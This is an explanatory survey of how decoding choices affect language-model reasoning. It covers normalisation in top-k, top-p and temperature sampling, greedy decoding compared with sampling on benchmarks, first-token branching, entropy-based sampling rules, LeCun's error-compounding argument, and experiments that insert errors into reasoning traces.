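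Kempton and Burrell illustrate the effect in top-k sampling with the context "The cat sat on". The decoder keeps two candidates for each of the next two words, which leaves four texts with probabilities of 0.18, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. One of the two least probable is *a fence*. Global normalisation divides its probability by the total of 0.26, giving 3.8%. Under local normalisation, the decoder first picks *a* over *the* with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, then picks *fence* from two equally likely words, giving 12.5%. The two words kept after *a* originally held only 20% of the next-word probability, so rescaling multiplies each by five. The words kept after *the* held 80%, so theirs are multiplied by only 1.25. As with B in the first example, local normalisation inflates the probability of texts that pass through a point where the model is uncertain about the next word.

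Kempton and Burrell define local normalisation distortion as the ratio of a text's probability under the local version of a rule to its probability under the global version. To measure it, they had Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, write 1,000 pairs of 100-token continuations of the word "The" under each setting. They calculated how much local normalisation changed the relative probability of the two texts in each pair. For a fair comparison, they matched the settings in each row below so that the three rules rescaled by about the same amount on average. The table gives the median change as a multiple.

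| Matched settings | Top-k | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5, τ = 0.86, p = 0.65 | about 18,000 | 392 | 98 |
| k = 50, τ = 0.95, p = 0.88 | 26 | 10 | 2.6 |
| k = 150, τ = 0.98, p = 0.95 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

At a temperature of 0.86, local normalisation changed the relative probability of two texts by a factor of at least 392 in half of the pairs. A change of only about 6% per token compounds to that factor over 100 tokens. Kempton and Burrell expect larger distortions at the more common temperatures of 0.7 and 0.8, and smaller ones in models that are more certain of the next token. Top-p distorts least because it keeps roughly the same share of the probability at each position, so the multiplier varies less between texts.

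They also prove that, for a given amount of variety in the output, global normalisation produces texts with the highest average log-probability. They use that average as a proxy for quality but acknowledge that it is imperfect, so the proof does not show that the texts are better.

An earlier experiment suggested that global decoding may produce worse text than local decoding. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared local and global versions of top-k and top-p on four Pythia models, small base models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models wrote open-ended text of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers scored the text with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, with higher scores being better.

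Global normalisation scored lower than local normalisation in most configurations. On the largest model, top-p with p = 0.9 scored 0.51 with local normalisation and 0.11 with global, and top-k with k = 50 scored 0.29 and 0.04. These gaps are much larger than the noise. Without truncation the two versions are identical, so the difference between their scores of 0.59 and 0.53 comes from sampling. The globally normalised texts were also more repetitive and often contained stray symbols or disjointed phrases.

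Gareev and colleagues offer three explanations. First, every added token lowers the probability of a text, so global normalisation favours short texts, whereas local normalisation scales the probabilities back up at each step. Second, the texts to which a model assigns the highest probability are often dull or repetitive, which researchers call the probability-quality paradox. Third, when a model repeats itself, the tokens that the decoder keeps already hold nearly all the probability, so local normalisation barely boosts the loop but does boost competing texts, which global normalisation does not.

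Kempton and Burrell reply that the two sets of results are compatible. They generated texts of a fixed length, while the global texts in the Pythia experiment were shorter than the local ones, by a factor of nearly four at some settings. MAUVE rewards variety as well as quality. The Pythia experiment also compared the two versions at the same k or p, where the global version produces less varied text, rather than at the same level of variety.

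The objections make it hard to tell how much of the drop in MAUVE came from lower quality and how much from shorter or less varied text. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that removing the distortion improves the writing. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because small base models writing without a prompt are very different from a current model solving a problem with one right answer. A decline in variety also matters less when only one answer is correct.

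### When the probable answer is wrong

A small change to the 2 + 2 example separates probability from correctness. Suppose the calculation contains a systematic error, so that after PLAN and CALC the model answers 5 with probability 0.95 and 4 with probability 0.05. The lookahead factors stay the same because they depend on how concentrated the futures are, not on which one is right. The power distribution at α = 4 still starts with PLAN 54.8% of the time, but it now gives the right answer only 31% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary sampling and 58% for low-temperature sampling at τ = 0.25. Greedy decoding is still always right because it guesses instead of calculating.

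The same reversal can happen in the A/B example. If B-x, B-y and B-z are three wordings of one correct answer, and A-x is a wrong answer that the model always words the same way, then the correct answer has a total probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding always produces the correct answer, but the power distribution at α = 4 produces it only 15.8% of the time because it treats each wording as a separate text.

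Tang and colleagues say they do not address whether the most probable text is the right goal. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution closely, the gains were noisy and depended on the model and the task. The mathematics shows which texts each decoding rule makes likely, but does not by itself show that probable texts are consistent or true.

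## Does a model reason better with greedy decoding or with sampling?

When a model writes one trace per question, greedy decoding usually gives more correct answers than ordinary sampling, especially in mathematics and programming. The gap shrinks or reverses for some tasks and models. Many results that appear to favour sampling come from experiments that allow it several attempts at each question.

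Which method does better can depend on the number of attempts. If each sampled trace has a 30% chance of being right, sixteen independent traces have a 99.7% chance of including at least one right answer. A greedy decoder that is right 40% of the time does better than one sample but much worse than sixteen, provided that someone can tell which of the sixteen is right.

### One greedy trace against one sampled trace

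Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling on GPT-4-Turbo and six open-weight instruction-tuned models. For each question, they took one greedy response, drew between 16 and 128 responses by ordinary sampling, and averaged the scores of the samples. This average estimates the score a user could expect from a single sampled response.

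The table shows scores for five of the models on four tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks and is scored by running the model's code, and MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges responses to open-ended requests. Each cell gives the score with greedy decoding, then the average score with sampling.

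| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Redux | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 | 83.2 / 82.2 | 34.9 / 35.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 64.4 / 61.7 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

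All seven models did better with greedy decoding than with sampling on GSM8K (by 0.7 to 11.5 points) and HumanEval (by 5.5 to 26.7 points). On AlpacaEval, six of the seven did better with sampling, but five of those gains were a point or less, about the size of the variation between sampling runs. Llama-3-8B also did better with sampling on the multiple-choice exam.

Model size had no consistent effect on how much sampling lowered scores compared with greedy decoding. On GSM8K, sampling lowered the Qwen2 models' scores by 17.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 26.6 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 7 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the drop grew with size, from 1.4 points at 6 billion parameters to 3.7 at 34 billion.

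These tests score final answers, and a right answer can come from a bad trace. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes. His parents won't sign him up again if the classes he attends end up costing more than $10 each, and the question is how many he can miss. He has to attend at least six (60 ÷ 10 = 6), so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B answered 4 with greedy decoding but was wrong in 89% of 128 sampled traces.

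The greedy trace in this example is unsound, although Song and colleagues present the example as a success for greedy decoding. The model calculates that each class costs $6, then subtracts that price from the number of classes, ten, to get 4, which makes no sense. The answer is right only because the number of classes and the parents' limit in dollars both happen to be ten. The experiment is good evidence that greedy decoding produces more right answers than ordinary sampling, but it doesn't establish that the greedy traces are sounder.

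### When the favourite answer is usually right

To see where the advantage comes from, suppose a model answers each question with a single token. On seven questions out of ten, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. On the other three, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong answer a higher one. Greedy decoding gets 70% of the questions right, while sampling gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%, on average.

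The result reverses if the right answer is usually the model's second most likely answer. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer 0.6 on every question, greedy decoding would never be right, and sampling would be right 40% of the time.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, prove more generally that greedy decoding is the best choice if the model is much more confident in its top answer than in the alternatives and its confidence closely matches how often it is right.

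Chen and colleagues then tested three models on questions about images, with six sampling methods at three temperatures. Greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the variation between runs in 24 of 27 comparisons. Sampling did better in only one, by 35.7% to 34.8%. That comparison used LLaVA-1.5, the model whose confidence in its top answers was least reliable. They had tuned the sampling methods' settings on the same questions, which should have helped sampling.

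Most answers in these tests were a letter, a number or a single word. The argument applies less directly to long traces, where greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer.

### Repetition in older models

Researchers originally turned to sampling because of problems with open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues reported in 2019 that greedy decoding and beam search often produce repetitive text, as Joshi and colleagues recount. Repeating a phrase can make the model more likely to repeat it again, and greedy decoding has no random draw that might break the loop.

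Repetition is less of a fault in mathematics, where a solution has to reuse the numbers in the problem. Song and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with a repetition penalty, a setting that changes the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty above 1 discourages their reuse, and one below 1 encourages it. The model did best on GSM8K at 0.9, and higher penalties made it worse. (Loops remain a problem in the much longer traces of reasoning-trained models.)

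### Results across temperatures

Newer studies often find little difference between greedy decoding and sampling at moderate temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They drew 1,024 traces per question at each temperature above 0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy of a single trace was nearly the same at every temperature on tests of mathematics, programming and social reasoning.

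Very high temperatures are more harmful. Song and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.5, Llama-3-8B struggled with GSM8K and HumanEval but still did relatively well on open-ended requests.

The effect can also depend on whether the model writes a long trace. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports results for six models on engineering tasks at temperatures between 0 and 1. Higher temperatures made most of the models worse when they answered without extended reasoning, but barely affected two Gemma 4 models. With its longer reasoning setting, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved as the temperature rose.

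*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, using only 60 questions per test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on mathematics with greedy decoding and 60.0% with sampling, a difference of four questions, which is weak evidence that greedy decoding is better. On a logic test, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 97.2% with sampling and about the same with greedy decoding.

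Some reported optimum temperatures rest on even weaker evidence. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that moderate temperatures work best. In 156 trials at each setting, the model answered correctly 49 times at temperature 0, 50 times at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 times at 1.0. The difference of one correct answer between temperature 0 and the moderate settings could easily be due to chance.

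In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models compressed to about two bits per parameter, sampling helped the larger model but not the smaller one. Raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to 0.6 increased Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, partly because the model was less likely to get stuck in a loop. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 16% to 17% at both temperatures, because compression had damaged the model too badly for sampling to help.

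### Changing only the first token

A greedy trace can fail because of its first token. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models a question followed by "A:", with no worked examples or request for reasoning. One question asked how many apples a child and father have in total if the child has three and the father has two more than the child. The most probable first token was *5*, which led to the wrong answer "5 apples". When they made the model start with *I*, the second most probable token, it worked out that the father has five apples and added three to get eight.

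Their method has four steps:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens.
2. Continue from each one with greedy decoding, which gives ten responses.
3. For each token of the final answer, subtract the probability of the second most probable token from that of the most probable one. The average of these differences is the answer confidence.
4. Return the response with the highest answer confidence.

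In another problem, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that, and the model has to find the price of sixteen. Greedy decoding gave $60, with an answer confidence of 0.029. When the response started with the tenth most likely first token instead, the model wrote out a full calculation and reached the right answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

Wang and Zhou compared ways of choosing among the ten responses. They tested Google's PaLM-2 Large on the first 100 GSM8K problems and on a set of questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

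| Method | GSM8K, first 100 | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Ten responses, highest sequence probability | 37% | 55% |
| Ten responses, highest probability adjusted for length | 51% | 57% |
| Ten responses, highest answer confidence | 72% | 95% |

Choosing the most probable of the ten complete responses was less accurate than greedy decoding. The responses with written reasoning were not consistently more probable than the bare answers, so a search for the most probable text would often have missed them. In the toy example with PLAN and GUESS, by contrast, the planned text was the most probable.

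One version of the method adds up the confidence of responses that give the same answer. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B. These gains required ten responses and a way to choose among them. Single sampled responses from Mistral-7B were worse than greedy ones, scoring 7.5% at a temperature of 0.7 and 6.4% with top-p sampling. Wang and Zhou explain that the model's first-token probabilities strongly favour direct answers, so sampling rarely produces the openings that lead to reasoning.

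Later work confirms that the better openings exist but may rank far below the most probable ones. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GCoT-Decoding* that the most probable first tokens often lead to near-copies of the same wrong response. Their method therefore tries first tokens at Fibonacci ranks (first, second, third, fifth, eighth and so on). It also returns to the first point where the model's confidence falls below a threshold and tries alternatives there.

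On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 17.9% with greedy decoding to 41.7%, compared with 36.3% for Wang and Zhou's method. On Mistral-7B, Wang and Zhou's method did better, scoring 21.9% against 18.0%. Greedy decoding also beat single samples at a temperature of 0.7 for all three models tested on GSM8K. The difference nearly disappeared on yes-or-no questions about sport, where most scores were close to chance.

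Instruction-tuned models usually write out their reasoning anyway, so a bad first token should matter less for them. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) looked for cases where GPT-4o and DeepSeek models gave a correct solution a higher probability than their greedy answer. They found limited evidence of this, but their only test was a puzzle about two trains.

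### Collapsed failures

Joshi and colleagues argue that greedy decoding "misdiagnoses reasoning ability" because it hides correct solutions that the model could have written. They tested eight open-weight models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and two versions of Mixtral, on the first 1,000 problems from each of GSM8K, SVAMP and StrategyQA. SVAMP contains arithmetic problems reworded to defeat shortcuts, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For each problem, they compared one greedy trace with 8, 16 or 32 traces sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9.

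In the paper, a problem is a collapsed failure if the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sampled answer is right. The collapsed failure rate is the percentage of greedy errors that are collapsed failures. The paper's summary table covers three models, with 16 samples per problem.

| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least one of 16 correct | Collapsed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | 31% |
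| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 73% | 26% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 64% | 72% | 21% |

These figures are weak evidence. The table's caption labels the values "simulated", and they don't fit the definition of the collapsed failure rate. Out of every 100 problems, DeepSeek's greedy answers were wrong on 33, and sampling found a right answer to at least 15 of those 33. The collapsed failure rate should therefore be at least 15/33, or 45%, rather than 31%.

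Even with reliable figures, the comparison would not show that a model reasons better with sampling. If a single sampled trace is wrong 95% of the time, sixteen of them still have a 56% chance of including a right answer, so the problem would probably count as a collapsed failure. On a yes-or-no question, sixteen coin tosses would miss the right answer only about once in 65,536 attempts.

Greedy decoding does better in another of the paper's categories, the "brittle success", where the greedy answer is right but fewer than 30% of the sampled answers are. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a sign that greedy decoding makes a model look more reliable than it is. But on such problems, a user would do much better with the greedy trace than with one sampled trace.

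A greedy error doesn't prove that a model is unable to produce a right answer. For example, Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's single samples were worse than its greedy responses on GSM8K and HumanEval. But when they drew many samples and used the known answers to pick the best, the same model outperformed GPT-4-Turbo on both tests.

In practice, the right answer is usually unknown, so a system that samples several answers needs another way to choose among them, such as a vote or a checking program. *CADENA* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs the steps used to build a 3D design, a task in which a program can compare each attempt with the target shape. Sampling twelve candidates at each step and keeping the best reduced one version's invalid designs from 12.04% to 0.36% on one dataset. The paper uses greedy decoding for its main results because the competing systems had only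 one attempt.

The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. *CarBoN* (2025) finds that low temperatures reach their best accuracy after a few samples, while higher temperatures benefit more from a large number of samples.

Wu and colleagues found the same contrast at a much larger scale. Single-trace accuracy barely changed with temperature, but with 1,024 attempts, models solved different hard problems at different temperatures. Combining all the temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than a temperature of 0.6 alone. Because this took about twelve times as many samples, they also tested whether extra samples at one temperature would do as well. For Qwen3-4B on a set of competition problems, 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no more problems than 1,024 did. The larger set contained more correct final answers, but GPT-5 reviewed the traces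 and judged the additional ones to be guesses.

Evidence about individual problems is weaker. Wu and colleagues describe a problem that the model solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true chance of success were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail about 13% of the time.

### Whether to sample at uncertain steps

A decoder can sample at some steps and take the most probable token at others, but researchers disagree about where randomness helps.

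*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues against sampling when the model is very uncertain. The model may be uncertain because there are several good continuations or because it doesn't know how to continue, and in the second case a random draw is likely to introduce an error. To see which explanation fits, the researchers fed models reference solutions and recorded how often the candidates at each rank matched the next token. When a model was uncertain, even its top choice was often wrong, and lower-ranked choices were wrong more often.

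This measure counts a token as wrong even if it begins a different but equally valid wording. Li and colleagues also found that traces with more uncertain steps were less likely to end in a right answer. That could be because harder problems cause more uncertainty, whichever tokens the decoder chooses.

A more direct experiment allowed sampling only when the top token's probability fell within a certain range, and used greedy decoding elsewhere. Sampling in the lowest range did not improve the accuracy of a majority vote and added little variety to the answers. The largest gains came from sampling when the top token's probability was between 0.3 and 0.6.

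Their Greedy-Threshold rule follows from this. The decoder takes the top token if its probability is below 0.3 and samples as usual otherwise. In the earlier example, *all* has a probability of 0.44 after *So long and thanks for*, so the decoder would sample. If no token had a probability above 0.25, it would take the most probable one.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on gpt-oss-20b with problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. The rule raised the proportion of correct traces from 48.7% with ordinary sampling to 55.2% on the 2024 problems, and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 problems. The average number of different answers in 32 attempts fell by less than two.

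On GSM8K, with a majority vote among 32 traces, the rule raised accuracy by 2.0 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 2.4 points for one with 1.5 billion, but made almost no difference at 3 billion. The smallest model gained more from min-p, which removes tokens much less probable than the top one at every step. Min-p raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 46.6%. Avoiding unlikely tokens throughout the trace therefore helped this model more than avoiding randomness at its most uncertain steps.

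Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for AIME problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was almost certain of them. The 20% with the highest entropy often included words such as *however*, *suppose* and *wait*, which can turn the reasoning in a new direction. The researchers call these forking tokens.

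The next experiment used separate temperatures for the forking tokens and the rest. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy much more at the forks than elsewhere. Raising it worked much better at the forks than at the other tokens, where it could produce nonsense.

The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because they use different definitions of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues count a token as a fork if its entropy is above 0.672, about the level of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The Greedy-Threshold rule would still sample at a 60/40 choice. It switches to greedy decoding only when the top probability is below 0.3, which requires at least four candidates and an entropy of about 1.3 or more. Li and colleagues' best range for sampling, a top probability of 0.3 to 0.6, includes many steps that Wang and colleagues would call forks. The remaining disagreement is about the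 most uncertain steps, and neither experiment tests the other's rule on them.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which choices matter. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens as part of planning, and finds that many of the others affect only the wording or a calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a high-entropy choice between *company* and *company's*, which makes almost no difference to the argument. Its method therefore substitutes one candidate for another, generates the rest of the trace, and checks whether the change affects what follows.

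## How does one wrong step affect the steps that follow?

Even a small chance of error at each token can add up over a long trace. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that this dooms any model that writes one token at a time. Let e be the chance that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the model can never undo one, the chance that a text of n tokens is correct is

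P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun showed this formula on a slide at New York University, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. With e = 0.001, the formula gives a 1,000-token text a 36.8% chance of being correct and a 10,000-token text a 0.0045% chance. Cutting e to 0.0001 raises the chance for the longer text to 36.8%, so reducing the error rate tenfold allows a text only ten times as long for the same chance of being correct.

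In posts collected in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but says only a non-autoregressive model could remove the problem. Brown University (2026) reports that he still regards large language models as essentially a dead end, partly because they learn mostly from text.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun states on his slide that errors are independent, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

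At the same average error rate, more texts are free of errors when the errors cluster. Suppose e still averages 0.001, but all the errors occur on the hardest tenth of questions, where the rate is 0.01. Texts answering the other nine-tenths contain no errors at any length, so about 90% of all texts are correct at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

For a single question, though, the argument doesn't need independence. If errors are final, the chain rule gives the chance of a correct text as

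(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the chance of an error at token t, given that there has been none so far. This product still shrinks towards zero if every eₜ stays above some fixed level. The argument therefore depends more on the other two assumptions: that every token carries a similar risk, and that the model can't recover.

Many tokens seem to carry very little risk of error. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured entropy and found that Qwen3-8B was almost certain of more than half the tokens it wrote. A model can be certain and wrong, but many of these tokens only finish a word or phrase. Suppose a trace contains 20 real decisions, each with a 2% chance of going wrong, and every other token is safe. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, whether the trace has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. Errors still compound with each decision, and harder problems usually need more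 decisions.

Recovery changes the result most. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each token, a trace that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. The chance of being on track after n tokens is then

π + (1 − π)(1 − e − r)ⁿ, where π = r/(e + r)

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the chance settles at π instead of zero. The table uses e = 0.001.

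| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 1,000 tokens | On track after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LeCun's assumption) | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.0001 | 39.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

In the last row, a model that makes an error takes 100 tokens on average to correct it. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to real success rates at different lengths, but has not reported results. *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* similarly argues that a model can write down a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

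Part of the disagreement is about what e measures in the formula. If every line of a text has to be right, as in a computer program, e includes wrong lines that the model later corrects. If only the final answer counts, e is the chance of a mistake that the model never corrects, which may be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes in the trace.

### How a model builds on its own error

Nothing in a model's context marks which earlier statements are true. In ordinary text, a calculation usually uses the figures just above it, so the most likely continuation after a wrong figure often uses that figure.

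In an example from *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more, and then gives away half of the total. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the start of a solution in which they had changed 42 + 14 = 56 to 42 + 14 = 54. The model halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Each step the model wrote follows from the text before it, but the solution as a whole contradicts the problem because it rests on a false sum.

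After one wrong step, a language model can make further false claims to support it, which researchers call snowballing. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models tended to answer yes or no immediately and explain afterwards. After a wrong "no", they would invent factors to support it. When asked about these false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models often made claims they could identify as false, because the claims fitted the answer they had already given. Asking for reasoning before the answer greatly reduced the errors, but sampling at a higher temperature did not.

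A wrong figure copied into later steps can make those steps wrong too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that mistakes in the context also make new ones more likely. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received some of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total, so the task needed no planning. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an old mistake did not count twice.

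They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at a later turn. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It also affected larger models, but models that reasoned before each answer were largely immune.

Self-conditioning clearly violates independence between steps. Because it begins only after the first error, it makes recovery harder but doesn't make an error-free trace less likely. Sinha and colleagues also use the same arithmetic as LeCun to draw a more hopeful conclusion. With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and with 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which looks small on a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with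 the same chance of success.

### What happens when researchers insert errors

The effect of a natural error is hard to isolate because errors occur more often on hard problems. Researchers can isolate it by inserting an error into a correct trace and comparing the results with and without the error.

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each kind of change to a solution, they took 100 problems and had the model finish each solution twice, once from the first part of a correct solution and once from the same part with the change.

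| Change to the partial solution | Average drop in accuracy (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| Different units, such as seconds for minutes | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

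Arithmetic errors did the most damage, almost all of it to small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. The 50–60% loss the paper's summary reports for small models refers to these two. Models of about 8 billion parameters lost 25 to 35 points. Larger models lost at most 8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none.

The models that recovered did so in different ways. In one problem, the researchers changed 40 − 7 = 33 to 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called the figure a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution, then gave the right figure without mentioning the wrong one. An error as obvious as this one is probably easier to catch than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

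Some changes caused wrong answers without adding a false calculation. One question asked how many minutes David needs to wash 64 windows, and the altered solution gave the time as 9,600 seconds. This equals the correct 160 minutes, but GPT-4o-mini answered 9600. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with the results on units, because many of the questions don't specify one. In another problem, where the correct answer was 45 squats, Ministral 8B read that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. It didn't adopt the equation, but it reinterpreted the whole question and answered 60.

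Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much less damage. They tested nine open-weight reasoning-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems. They cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Three were meant to mislead: a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of a trace about something else. The other four were random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.

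The model then continued eight times from the altered trace, and the researchers counted a problem as robust if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models scored nearly perfectly for most changes. The smallest model was the weakest, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps in the same trace, with their own reasoning in between.

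Recovery often began with a word such as "Wait". Sentences expressing doubt made up 15% of an unaltered trace, but their share jumped after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it added no error. It had removed much of the doubt from the text, and the models continued in the same confident style.

To test whether doubt itself helps, the researchers added "Wait" directly after each change in the logic problems. This raised robustness by 7 to 21 points after the start of an unrelated trace, but by less than one point after a wrong step, perhaps because the models already recover from most wrong steps.

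Recovery also takes more tokens. A wrong step lengthened the traces of eight of the nine models by 9% to 32%. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote nearly five times as much, but it also did so after a harmless change.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- **Training.** All of von Recum and colleagues' models had learned to write long traces, in which a model often questions what it has just written. Aravindan and Kejriwal's small models were mostly ordinary instruction-tuned ones.
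- **The altered text.** A reasoning-trained model was continuing its own trace. The GSM8K models received a partial solution from someone else, and a model that follows instructions may treat such a text as given.
- **Room to recover.** The GSM8K solutions have three to ten steps, and the final answer usually depends on the altered figure. A long trace leaves more space to return to the problem, and its answer may not depend on the inserted step.
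- **Selection and scoring.** Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, and scored a majority of eight answers. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, at least five of eight will be right 99.5% of the time.

Size alone can't account for the gap. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points after an arithmetic error. DeepSeek's reasoning-trained version of the same model had a robustness of 94% when von Recum and colleagues altered its traces 30% of the way through. The comparison suggests that training matters, but the tasks and scores were too different to show how much. (How training teaches recovery belongs with reasoning-trained models in general.)

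Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's altered trace. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, was robust on 97% of problems when it took over from the weakest model. The weakest model was robust on only 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B, about the same as on its own traces. Robustness therefore depended far more on the ability of the model that continued the trace than on the quality of the trace it was given.

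These scores count right answers, which a model can reach without a sound argument. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, showed models their most typical reasoning trace for a question and told them not to reuse any of it. The more capable models were about as accurate when they reasoned differently, but their answers depended less on the steps they wrote.

### Pivotal tokens and critical windows

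A model may generate hundreds of tokens that make no difference to whether it solves a problem, and then one that causes it to fail. Researchers find such tokens by resampling. They cut a trace after a token and let the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. A token that sharply changes this chance is called a pivotal token.

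Suppose the chance of success is 60%, and the next token is either *multiply*, with probability 0.75, or *add*, with probability 0.25. After *multiply* the chance is 75%, and after *add* it is 15%. The weighted average is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 15%, which equals the original 60%. The average always equals the current chance if the same decoding rule produces both the trace and the continuations, so the chance of success doesn't decline on average as a trace gets longer. If one possible next token would lower it, another would raise it.

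Under LeCun's assumptions, the chance of reaching a correct final answer would rise slightly with every correct token and fall to zero at the first error. In a trace with pivotal tokens, the chance stays roughly constant for long stretches and jumps up or down at a few tokens.

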